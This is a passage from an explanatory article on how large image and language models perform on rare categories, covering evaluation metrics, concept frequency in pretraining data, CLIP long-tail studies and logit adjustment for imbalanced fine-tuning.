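# Rare categories and the reliability of large models on infrequent but critical cases

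## What a rare category is and how accuracy on it is measured

A rare category is a class, concept or situation that makes up a small share of a dataset, such as a disease with a few hundred known patients, an unusual contaminant in a food recall notice, or a person lying on a motorway. Most real datasets contain many rare categories. A few common categories, called the head of the distribution, supply most of the examples, and a long tail of uncommon ones supplies the rest.

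Large pretrained models learn from data of this shape. Pretraining fits a model to a very large general collection of text or images, most of it from the web. Zero-shot use means applying the model to a task without any labelled examples from that task. Fine-tuning means training it further on examples that people have labelled with the right answers. With retrieval, software looks up outside documents or records and passes them to the model with the question. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, for example by averaging or voting.

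It is hard to tell whether such models do systematically worse on rare categories, because researchers and companies mostly report a single average over all test cases, which a rare category hardly affects. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) gives the example of a medical imaging system that has high overall accuracy but consistently misses a rare, aggressive subtype of cancer.

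Accuracy on rare categories matters for safety because many of the most harmful errors happen in uncommon situations. A driving system spends nearly all its time in ordinary traffic, so a tester could ride along for months without seeing it encounter a fallen motorcyclist. Such errors are also hard for people to catch. Badhe and colleagues point out that users often ask a language model about an obscure subject because they cannot check the answer themselves, and the model sounds no less confident on such subjects.

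### Three kinds of rarity

A category can be rare in the pretraining data, in the labelled data for a particular task, or in the world, meaning among the cases a system will encounter in use. A category's prevalence is the share of real cases that belong to it. These three frequencies are often correlated, but they can differ widely, as they do for medical shorthand.

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, collected abbreviations from one hospital's discharge notes and wrote 100 test questions, each asking what one abbreviation stands for. They then estimated how many documents in Dolma, a public pretraining collection of 4.5 terabytes, use each abbreviation in its clinical sense, by having a language model judge samples of up to 500 documents per term. "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appears 10,766 times in the hospital notes but in only an estimated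 12 Dolma documents. "GBM", for the brain tumour glioblastoma, appears 1,824 times in the notes and in an estimated 204,000 or so Dolma documents. The test gives both terms the same weight, one question out of 100, regardless of how often they appear in either source.

AVSS is not an isolated case. Across all the terms, the rank correlation between the hospital counts and the Dolma counts was only 0.15, too weak to distinguish from no relation. Every model that Jia and colleagues tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed the AVSS question. A hospital relying on its own records would have expected the models to handle such a common phrase.

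Each kind of rarity needs its own measurement, and all of these measurements are imperfect. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) estimated how often concepts appear in pretraining data. They asked a language model for synonyms of each concept, searched hundreds of millions of image captions for those words, and used a second language model to remove false matches, such as "tiger shark" for the animal tiger. This method works only if the developer has published the pretraining data. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) notes that the frequency of each class is often unknown for models trained on images scraped from the web. This was less of a problem in early image-recognition research because it often used artificially balanced datasets.

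Labelled examples are easy to count, but the cutoff between rare and common differs from one dataset to the next. *Med-AR* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models, sorts findings into head, medium and tail separately within each of four datasets, so a "tail" finding in one may be far more frequent than one in another. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) counts a disease as rare if it falls in the bottom quarter by number of mentions in the training corpus, which means at most 3 mentions for one benchmark and at most 30 for another. Estimates of prevalence in the world come from sources outside machine learning, such as the disease registers that define an ultra-rare disease as one affecting fewer than ten people in a million.

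Badhe and colleagues found no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge in the literature they surveyed. They doubt that web frequency alone could define it, because a fact that rarely appears on the general web may be basic knowledge in materials science or contract law.

### Difficulty and severity

A category can be common and still be hard for a model. *From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) tested chest X-ray models on several common findings. One group of models scored 63% on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and 84% on pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. Atelectasis is common, so rarity is not a plausible explanation for the 21-point gap.

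A rare category can also be comparatively easy, at least as a test presents it. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave ten models 360 published radiology teaching cases and 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital, and had radiologists grade the diagnoses from 0 to 3. When given only the written history, nine of the ten models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones in the teaching cases; OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.60 against 0.37. On the hospital cases, the order reversed for seven of the ten. Editors choose teaching cases for what they can teach, and the collection is on the public web, so the models may have been trained on it. Either would help with rare diseases in the teaching set but not with the same diseases in a hospital. However, the hospital set contained only 31 rare cases,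 so the reversal is only suggestive.

Accuracy alone often doesn't show whether a model does badly on a category because it is rare or because it is hard to tell apart from others. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, correctly identifies 60 to 80% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard set of a thousand image classes, but Parashar and colleagues report that it scores below 10% on the night snake. The night snake is among the rarest ImageNet concepts in the captions they searched, but it is also a small brown snake in a test that includes more than a dozen other kinds of snake.

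Severity, the harm that follows from an error, is separate from rarity. Mislabelling a night snake in a photo archive does almost no harm. A category's expected harm per case handled is its prevalence multiplied by the share of its cases that the system misses and the harm from each miss. If a common category makes up half of all cases, and a system misses 2% of them at 1 unit of harm each, the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.01. If a rare category makes up one case in a thousand, and the system misses half of them at 100 units each, the expected harm is 0.001 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.05. The rare category produces a twentieth as many errors as the common one but five times the harm. An engineer who set priorities by error count would therefore work on the less harmful category first. For this reason, Badhe and colleagues suggest reporting results by the criticality of the domain as well as by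 frequency.

### Recall, precision and macro F1

For any one category, a test sorts a system's results into true alarms (the system flags a case that does belong to the category), false alarms (it flags a case that does not) and misses. The rest are cases that the system rightly left alone. Three measures follow:

- Recall is the share of true members that the system finds: true alarms ÷ (true alarms + misses).
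- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms).
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the smaller of the two. If a category makes up 2% of the cases, a system that flags every case has a recall of 100% and a precision of 2%. Its F1 is under 4%, although the ordinary average of the two figures is 51%.

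Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all categories, so a category with ten cases counts as much as one with ten thousand. Overall accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, weights each category by its size. For example, suppose 200 of 10,000 cases, or 2%, belong to a rare category. One system labels every case ordinary. Another, a mediocre detector, finds 150 of the 200 rare cases and raises 300 false alarms.

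| | Calls everything ordinary | Mediocre detector |
|---|---|---|
| Rare cases found, of 200 | 0 | 150 |
| False alarms, of 9,800 ordinary cases | 0 | 300 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| Recall on the rare category | 0% | 75% |
| Precision on the rare category | none (no alarms) | 33% |
| Macro F1 over both categories | 0.49 | 0.72 |

The system that never predicts the rare category is 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the other. Macro F1 reverses the ranking if we follow the usual convention of giving the first system an F1 of zero on that category.

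Macro F1 is noisy when a category has few test cases. With only five, one lucky hit raises the category's recall by 20 percentage points, and its score still counts as much in the average as any other category's. Macro F1 also doesn't account for severity, so a trivial rare category gets the same weight as a lethal one.

Some tasks call for a ranking rather than a yes or no. For these, Recall@1 is the share of cases in which the system ranks the right answer first. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026), who organised the chest X-ray competition described in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, ranked entries by mean average precision. This measure summarises precision across all alarm thresholds for each finding, then averages over findings, again giving each the same weight. They used the more familiar area under the ROC curve only as a secondary measure. It is the probability that a system scores a random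 case with the finding above a random case without it, and Dong and colleagues consider it misleading when cases without the finding vastly outnumber those with it.

### False alarms at low prevalence

The trouble with vast numbers of other cases is easiest to see by counting. Suppose that one item in 10,000 belongs to a dangerous category, that a detector finds 95% of those items, and that it wrongly flags just 1% of everything else. By most standards this is a good detector. Run it on a million items:

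- 100 items belong to the category. The detector finds 95 and misses 5.
- 999,900 items do not. The detector flags 1% of them, which is 9,999.

Of 10,094 alarms, 95 are right, a precision of 0.94%. More than 99 alarms in every hundred are false. In general, with prevalence π, recall r and false-alarm rate f,

precision = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f).

When π is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is small too. For half of this detector's alarms to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision to only 0.99%.

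How much these false alarms matter depends on what each alarm triggers. If it sends an item to a human reviewer, the detector has cut the number of items to review from a million to about ten thousand and kept 95 of the 100 that matter, which may be a very good result. But a detector with the same error rates would be unusable if each alarm made a car brake hard on a motorway. Overall accuracy doesn't help with either decision, because the detector gets 99.0% of the items right, while a system that never raised an alarm would get 99.99%.

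### How many true cases a test needs

A test with no misses is more reassuring the more true cases it includes. Under a rule from medical statistics, if a system catches all n true cases in a test, its real miss rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 3/n.

If the system misses a fraction p of true cases, the chance that it catches n independent cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The approximation is good for samples larger than about 30. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug regulators use it when a trial records no instance of a feared side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that it also holds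 for subgroups, with n as the size of the subgroup. A rare category is a subgroup with a small n, so its bound is loose.

To show that a system misses no more than 1% of a category, a tester needs 300 true cases, and the system must identify all of them. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, finding that many takes about 3 million randomly drawn items. A single miss raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs some 470 cases to support the same claim. Even if a model had gotten all 31 rare cases right in the hospital half of Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the result could not have established a miss rate below about 10%.

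The cases must also be independent, and someone must have found them without the system's help. Three hundred video frames of one pedestrian are closer to one case than to 300. Reviewers who look only at items the system has flagged will never find a miss. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the equivalent point about drugs, that a report of zero events means little unless one knows how thoroughly anybody looked. More ambitious claims need far more data. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, a study of diagnosis by language models, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) calculate that certifying 80% accuracy on just the tenth of cases in which a system is most confident would take about 26,600 patients with ultra-rare diseases, compared with the 4,780 they had.

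Few testers can sample millions of items, so most seek out rare cases and build a test set that over-represents them. Dong and colleagues built one of their test sets this way, choosing 79 X-rays from a second hospital source to include unusual findings. Such a set can give a fair estimate of recall, provided that the collected cases are no clearer or more famous than the ones a clinic sees. It can't give a fair estimate of precision, which depends on how common the rare cases are. The detector from the last section, with its 95% recall and 1% false-alarm rate, has a precision of 99% on a test set that is half rare cases, but 0.94% in use, where 1 item in 10,000 is a rare case.

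### When a gap counts as systematic

A lower score on a rare category may be due only to hard cases, bad labels or an unsuitable averaging method. Underperformance is systematic if the gap persists across models and domains after accounting for all three.

The best way to check how difficult cases are is to test another method on them. Jiang and colleagues found that eight small language models ranked the correct disease first in at most 4.6% of ultra-rare cases, while a program that compares a patient's findings with curated disease profiles did so in 25.6%. If the program's score is accurate, the cases contained the evidence needed for a diagnosis and the language models failed to use it. But the score may be inflated because the patient records and disease profiles partly share their sources. Under a stricter control, it could be as low as 5.2%.

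Label errors distort measured accuracy more in small categories than in large ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases with 200 rare ones, suppose annotators wrongly mark 1% of the ordinary cases as rare. The category then appears to have 298 members, 98 of them mislabeled, and a system that made no mistakes would appear to miss a third of them. Expert annotators help, but they also disagree. For 49 of the 79 X-rays in Dong and colleagues' external test set, the first two radiologists gave conflicting answers and a third decided the label.

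The choice of average can change the size of a gap several times over. In the data of Jiang and colleagues, one well-known condition, neurofibromatosis type 1, accounted for 405 of the 1,167 patients with less rare diseases. When the researchers counted every patient equally, the small models did 8.6 to 25.1 times better on the less rare diseases than on the ultra-rare ones. When they counted every disease equally, using the same predictions, the ratio fell to between 1.9 and 6.1. A gap remains, but quoting only the first set of figures would badly overstate it.

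The choice of models to test also matters. For much larger models, the ratio on the same patients, counted one by one, was between 2.2 and 2.6. A gap meets the criterion if it is still present in the newest models, even if it narrows with every generation, but not if it appears only in small or outdated models. Such a gap will still matter to a hospital that can afford to run only those models.

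## Image-text models and the frequency of concepts on the web

Image-text models are useful for studying rarity in pretraining data because several of their training datasets are public. OpenAI released CLIP, the best-known of these models, in 2021 but kept its training data private. OpenCLIP, an open re-creation, was trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B, public datasets of roughly 400 million and 2 billion captioned web images.

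### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of image-caption pairs and adjusts both networks so that an image's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own caption, and away from those of the other captions in the batch. If s_ij is the similarity between image i and caption j (the cosine of the angle between their vectors), the loss for image i is

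−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) ÷ Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ],

where the sum runs over every caption in the batch and τ is a constant, learned in training, that sets how strongly small differences in similarity count. A matching term compares each caption with every image.

To classify a picture with CLIP, a user writes a short text for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a night snake", and picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. Averaging over many phrasings usually improves accuracy, and OpenAI supplied a set of 80 for ImageNet. Although this use is called zero-shot, CLIP may well have seen many thousands of captioned pictures of tigers during pretraining and only a handful of night snakes.

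### Counting a concept in the pretraining data

Parashar and colleagues' caption search uses one language model to supply synonyms and another to filter the captions. It requires few computing resources because it ignores the images. The captions of LAION-400M take up about 60 gigabytes, compared with some 10 terabytes for the full collection. The researchers adjusted the definitions given to the filter until more than 85% of the captions it kept in a small sample were relevant. They could not measure how many relevant images the search missed, and it necessarily misses anything that appears in an image but not in its caption.

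In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) searched captions and pictures separately. A caption counted as a match if it contained every word of the concept's name, in any grammatical form. For the pictures they used RAM++, a tagging model that estimates the probability that an image contains a given concept, and accepted only tags above 0.7. The final count includes only pairs in which both caption and picture match. Checking the pictures matters because web captions often describe something the picture doesn't show. The caption and picture shared no identified concept in 5% of LAION-400M pairs and in 36% of pairs from YFCC-15M, a collection of Flickr photos. The researchers also judged 200 pairs from each collection by eye and got similar figures, 7% and 40.5%.

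Such counts are least reliable for the rarest concepts. A caption about a snake someone saw at night matches the text search for "night snake", and only the image tagger can reject it. The search also often misses relevant images. The study's largest model trained on LAION-400M scored 60.4% on concepts with a count of zero, slightly better than its 58.9% on concepts with one to ten matches. Related concepts may explain some of that success, but more likely the search missed many images the model had trained on.

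### Accuracy and the logarithm of frequency

Udandarao and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets appeared in five pretraining collections, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs. They tested ten CLIP models on classification and on matching pictures with captions, and 24 models that generate images from text. In the CLIP tests, average accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency. The table gives their classification results for four models, in percent, and the average gain for each tenfold increase in frequency, calculated from the first and last frequency bands. ResNet-50 is an older design of image network, and ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 are smaller and larger versions of a newer design.

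| Pretraining data and model | 1–10 matches | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ResNet-50 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 44.3 | 10.1 |
| CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 | 10.5 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/16 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 | 6.2 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 | 5.9 |

A log-linear relation has the form

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(n),

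where n is the number of matching pairs and b is the gain per tenfold increase. One more percentage point therefore multiplies n by 10^(1/b). For the third model in the table, b is 6.2, so each added point takes about 1.45 times as many examples. For a concept with 100 examples, that is 45 more. For one with 10,000, it is 4,500 more. Ten points take about 41 times as many, so a concept would have to go from 100 examples to 4,100 for the first ten points and to nearly 170,000 for the next ten. A developer who hoped to get 41 times as many night snakes by collecting more of the same web would have to expand 400 million pairs to more than 16 billion.

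The line is only approximate. For that model, accuracy rose by 5.0, 4.2 and 9.4 points over the three tenfold increases in frequency. In the smaller collections, accuracy dipped among the most frequent concepts, which Udandarao and colleagues attribute to ambiguous words such as "watch" and "fly" and to broad ones such as "dog". The calculation also compares different concepts, so it predicts the effect of adding pictures of one concept only if frequency causes the difference in accuracy.

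The researchers ran two controls. The first tested whether frequent concepts score well only because the pretraining data contains near-copies of the test images. It used a CLIP model trained on a 200-million-pair version of LAION from which 50 million of the images most similar to test images had been removed. Accuracy fell considerably, but the log-linear trend remained. Concept frequencies are correlated across the web collections, with coefficients from 0.63 to 0.97, so the second control used models trained on SynthCI-30M, a collection of 30 million artificial image-caption pairs with a different mix of concepts. The trend appeared there too. Neither control addresses the possibility that rare concepts are harder to recognise for other reasons.

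### Let It Wag!

Udandarao and colleagues then built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the concepts they found least often in LAION-400M. It has 130,000 web images, spread evenly over those concepts. The median concept had about 98 matching image-text pairs in LAION-400M. Many of the concepts are bird species, snakes, dog breeds and aircraft variants, and a few are household items such as ladles and eggnog.

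All 40 CLIP-type models tested did worse on Let It Wag! than on ImageNet. The paper's main text gives the drop as up to 20 percentage points, but its full results show drops of 11.5 to 36.8 points, with 26 of the 40 above 20. OpenAI's largest model in the comparison fell from 75.5% to 45.3%. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the gap shrank with model size, from 24.8 points for the smallest to 16.6 for the largest. Training data mattered too. A model trained on Google's WebLI collection and another trained on DataComp-DFN, a heavily filtered public collection, both scored 83.4% on ImageNet, but on Let It Wag! the first scored 67.3% and the second 71.9%.

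Rarity can't explain the whole gap, because many of the classes, like the night snake in ImageNet, have close lookalikes in the same test. On the other hand, a model choosing among 290 classes has fewer wrong answers to choose from than one choosing among ImageNet's thousand. A cleaner test would compare species that have equally close lookalikes and differ only in how often they appear online.

### Frequent synonyms and balanced retrieval

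Parashar and colleagues compared frequent and infrequent classes within the same datasets, defining the tail as the 20% of classes with the fewest matching captions. On ImageNet, an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M scored 64.8% on head classes and 55.2% on tail classes. The version trained on LAION-2B, which has several times as much data, scored 68.0% and 61.0%, narrowing the gap from 9.6 points to 7.0. They saw similar imbalances in models with private training data, and found that GPT-4V, then OpenAI's image-reading chatbot, also failed on the night snake.

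Their remedy, called REAL, comes in two versions. REAL-Prompt changes only the words used for each class. A language model lists synonyms for the class name, and a search finds which of them is most common in the pretraining captions. "Cash machine" becomes "ATM", which is ten times as frequent in LAION, and "thorn apple" becomes "datura". REAL-Linear also retrieves up to 500 pretraining images per class by caption search and trains a linear classifier on CLIP's vectors for those images and the class names. It then adds this classifier's weights to those of the REAL-Prompt classifier. CLIP itself does not change. The table gives average accuracy over nine datasets for the LAION-400M model.

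| Method | Head | Tail | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's standard prompts | 65.7% | 52.5% | 13.2 points |
| REAL-Prompt | 67.8% | 56.9% | 10.9 points |
| REAL-Linear | 72.5% | 56.0% | 16.5 points |

REAL-Linear was the better method overall, but it helped common classes about twice as much as rare ones and so widened the gap. For rare classes, changing the class name helped slightly more than REAL-Linear did. One plausible reason is that a search for 500 good pictures of a rare concept soon runs out of results. The developers of MetaCLIP, a CLIP-type model, capped each query at 20,000 images to balance the data, but Parashar and colleagues note that more than half of the queries found fewer than 50. On ImageNet alone, however, REAL-Linear helped rare classes a little more than common ones, by 3.7 points against 3.0.

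The success of REAL-Prompt means that some of CLIP's apparent failures to recognize rare things are caused by rare names in the prompts. REAL-Prompt changes those names but leaves CLIP's image network the same, so where accuracy rises, the model could already tell the pictures apart. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, the new names raised accuracy from 68.0% to 76.6%.

Both versions need few resources. Asking a language model for synonyms costs about ten cents per thousand classes. For ImageNet, REAL-Linear needed six hours of retrieval, two minutes of training and 25 gigabytes of storage. REACT, an earlier retrieval method, needed 200 hours of retrieval, 256 hours of training and 10 terabytes of storage. Its better variant averaged 65.5% over eight datasets, compared with 67.8% for REAL-Linear.

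### Why CLIP suffers less than supervised models

CLIP's accuracy rises strongly with concept frequency, but it follows frequency less closely than the accuracy of supervised models, which train on images with fixed class labels. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found this in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* by comparing the two methods with the same type of image network and the same images. The correlation between CLIP's accuracy on each class and the class's frequency weakened further as the amount of data grew. The slopes in the table of four models fit this pattern, since the two LAION-400M models gain less from each tenfold increase in frequency than those trained on smaller collections.

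Their main explanation is that CLIP compares each image with fewer classes at each training step than a supervised model does. A supervised model scores every image against all the classes, so each of the many pictures of a common class also pushes down the scores of every rare one. CLIP compares an image only with the captions in the same batch, so it doesn't push down the scores of classes missing from that batch. A batch of 1,024 pairs from their smaller dataset contained about 600 of its 1,000 classes. To test the idea, Wen and colleagues trained supervised models that considered only a random subset of classes at each step. The models' bias towards common classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on captions that only named the class. Subsets of around 100 classes worked best. The sampling has a similar purpose to the corrections for class frequency that engineers apply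 when they fine-tune on unbalanced labels.

More descriptive captions and more varied images also reduced the bias. The imbalance of web data did not help, since models trained on web images were less biased when the researchers matched the class frequencies to those of the less skewed dataset.

These findings are compatible with the log-linear relation. Udandarao and colleagues averaged accuracy over all the concepts in each frequency band, which hides the variation between concepts, so the averages can lie close to a straight line even if frequency predicts accuracy poorly for any single concept. Wen and colleagues show that CLIP is less sensitive to frequency than supervised models are, but they do not show that it is insensitive.

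### Does rarity cause the failures?

The best evidence that frequency itself matters comes from experiments that vary it. In *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) grouped the pretraining images into 50,000 clusters of similar pictures and changed how often training drew on each cluster. A cluster of c images received a share of the training samples proportional to c^α. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary random sampling, while α = 0 gives every cluster the same share. They settled on α = 0.2, so a cluster a thousand times larger than another gets only about four times as many samples (1,000^0.2 ≈ 4).

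On DataComp-DFN, this rebalancing raised accuracy on Let It Wag! from 36.2% to 46.5%, and on ImageNet from 66.2% to 69.2%. Both models had the same design and were trained on the same number of samples, with a fresh half of the data on each pass, so the gain comes from the rebalancing. In shorter training runs, accuracy on Let It Wag! was 13.4% with random sampling, 20.2% at α = 0.2 and 19.5% with equal shares. It was 5.1% at α = 2, which favours large clusters even more than the web does.

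So the mix of training data does affect accuracy on rare concepts, but rebalancing narrowed the gap between the two tests by only about a quarter, from 30.0 points to 22.7. Some of the remaining gap may be due to rarity, because rebalancing shows the model the same few photographs more often without adding new ones. The rest could be due to how similar the classes are. Compared with training on a fixed random half of the data, rebalancing raised accuracy on 200 bird species from 50.7% to 65.2% but lowered accuracy on car models from 83.7% to 74.7%.

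Developers differ on whether to flatten the distribution of concepts in training data. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a series of openly available models from Alibaba, describes sampling prominent real-world entities more heavily and including obscure ones in smaller proportions. Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, leave the choice to the developer. They annotated 128 million image-text pairs from the web with the concepts each contains, so that developers can select training batches by concept.

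Counts of individual concepts miss rare combinations of common ones. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a test of CLIP on ImageNet photos with a second object pasted in. CLIP's accuracy in naming the original object correlated at 0.75 with how often the two concepts appear together in the pretraining data, relative to chance. The associated accuracy gap was 10 points, and fine-tuning on edited images reduced it to 1 point.

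### Scoring methods and label errors

Most people now use image recognition through multimodal language models, which combine an image network, often a CLIP-type one, with a chatbot. These models answer in free text, so someone has to decide how to turn an answer into a class. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, found that this decision can matter more than the choice of model. On one set of 625 ImageNet pictures, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when it chose among four options with random wrong answers. It scored 90.7% when the wrong answers were classes that a strong classifier tends to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% when the prompt listed all 1,000 class names.

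LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, gave an answer outside the list of classes for 26.8% of pictures. Earlier studies had counted such answers as errors. When Kisel and colleagues matched each one to the listed class closest in meaning, the model's accuracy rose from 43.4% to 52.7%.

The reference labels are also flawed. The researchers relabelled the 31,250 test pictures in 625 of ImageNet's classes. They found that 38% of the pictures showed objects from more than one class, and that nearly 10% had at least one valid label but the original was not among them. Under the new labels, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4% for GPT-4o, from 68.7% to 76.7% for Qwen3-VL, and from 37.1% to 47.9% for the open model PaliGemma 2. EVA-02, a supervised model trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at 90%. Its lead over GPT-4o fell from 13.7 points to 7.7, so almost half of the apparent gap came from the original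 labels. The new scoring is somewhat generous, since it accepts any of a picture's valid labels and counts every answer as right for the 4% of pictures with no valid label.

This correction has little bearing on rare categories. The 375 classes that Kisel and colleagues left out are mostly wild animals that only an expert can tell apart, and presumably include the night snake. Wrong labels may be especially common in these classes, but they would have to be extraordinarily common to explain a score below 10%. If a fifth of the night snake pictures were mislabelled, a perfect model would still score about 80%. Udandarao and colleagues checked the labels of Let It Wag! by hand, but some may still be wrong, because confirming that a photo shows a particular finch takes an ornithologist's expertise.

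### Results from 2025 and 2026

CLIP-type models newer than those tested in the 2024 papers have improved on the same rare concepts but still do worse on them than on ImageNet. With a longer training run, the best model of Liang and colleagues reached 52.0% on Let It Wag!, compared with 37.9% for OpenAI's original model of the same size, using about 3% of the training compute. It scored 72.6% on ImageNet, 20.6 points higher. Better average accuracy does not guarantee better accuracy on rare concepts. HQ-CLIP, a recent model trained on machine-written captions, beat a standard model on ImageNet by 70.6% to 68.7% but lost to it on Let It Wag! by 38.2% to 42.4%.

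For multimodal language models, the nearest equivalent is *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. It tests whether models can name what a picture shows, from common objects to rarities, with questions that require no further reasoning. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.4%, Kimi K2.5 46.3%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 36.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 28.0%. Newer models have since replaced all four.

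The models did relatively well on brands and sports and much worse on nature and culture, where they often gave a generic answer such as "flower" instead of a species. The Decoder suggests that brands and sports are better represented on the web. That is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of broad subjects rather than on counts, since the companies do not publish their training data. Giving a generic answer is also a different failure from naming the wrong species. It may be harmless in a photo album, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a plant is poisonous.

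A competing explanation for such failures is that the models have learned about the species from text but cannot connect that knowledge with the picture. *FIKA-Bench* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes errors on closely related categories to this kind of mismatch. If that is right, more text about a rare species would help little, but more captioned pictures of it might help a great deal. *FIKA-Bench* itself tests another remedy by removing the questions that strong models can answer unaided and measuring whether a system can find the missing knowledge for the rest.

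## Fine-tuning pretrained image models on unbalanced labels

Most users of a pretrained image model can't change how often a concept appeared in its pretraining data, but they can choose how to fine-tune the model on their own labelled examples. Those examples are usually unbalanced too, and the fine-tuning method strongly affects performance on the rare classes. Much of the evidence comes from one benchmark, ImageNet-LT ("long-tailed").

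### The ImageNet-LT benchmark

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*, built ImageNet-LT by discarding most of ImageNet's training pictures. They used a Pareto distribution, a standard long-tailed curve, to decide how many pictures to keep in each class. The dataset has 115,800 pictures in 1,000 classes, with 1,280 pictures in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. Researchers report accuracy separately for many-shot classes (more than 100 training pictures), medium-shot classes (20 to 100) and few-shot classes (fewer than 20). The published averages imply that about one class in seven is few-shot.

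The test set has 50,000 images, 50 per class, according to *Long-Tailed Recognition by Mutual Information Maximization between Latent Features and Ground-Truth Labels* (2023). Because it is balanced, overall accuracy equals the average recall over all classes.

These classes are rare only in the labelled data. A class with five training pictures may be a familiar object with many thousands of captioned photos on the web. This difference matters a great deal when the comparison includes pretrained models.

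### Why ordinary training favours common classes

For a picture x, a classifier gives each class y a raw score f_y(x), called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the correct class, averaged over the training pictures.

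That average is lowest when the output for class y equals the actual share of class y among training pictures that look like x. By Bayes' rule, this share is

P(y | x) = P(x | y) × π_y ÷ P(x),

where P(x | y) is the probability that a picture of class y looks like x, and π_y is the share of class y in the training data. Even a perfectly trained classifier therefore leans towards common classes, because its output contains π_y as a factor. If future pictures have the same mix of classes, this minimises the total number of errors. On a balanced test set it costs accuracy.

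Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, set out to minimise the balanced error instead, which is the average of the error rates of the individual classes. The best classifier by this standard picks the class with the highest P(x | y), however common it is. P(x) is the same for every class, so dividing each output by π_y gives the right ranking. For logits, the division becomes the subtraction of a logarithm, and the rule is to choose the class that maximises

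f_y(x) − τ log π_y.

Setting τ = 1 gives the exact correction, and τ = 0 gives back the ordinary classifier.

Suppose 99% of training pictures show class A and 1% show class B, and for a certain picture the classifier outputs 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B. Dividing each output by its class's share of the training pictures gives 0.70 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.71 for A and 0.30 ÷ 0.01 = 30 for B. When the two results are rescaled to add up to 1, B gets 30 ÷ 30.71 ≈ 0.98. Seeing the picture raised the classifier's probability of B from 1% to 30%, so the picture's appearance favours B by about 42 to 1, and the ordinary classifier picks A only because A is so common.

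Developers can apply the correction to a finished classifier, or build it into training by adding τ log π_y to each score in the loss and leaving it out at test time. Using both methods would apply the correction twice. On ImageNet-LT, Menon and colleagues raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 46.9% to 50.3% by correcting the finished classifier, and to 51.1% by building the correction into training.

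### When logit adjustment fails

Logit adjustment shifts a class's score by the same amount for every image. If the network's features for a rare class are too poor to distinguish its images from those of a common class, the shift can only reduce errors on one class by increasing errors on the other.

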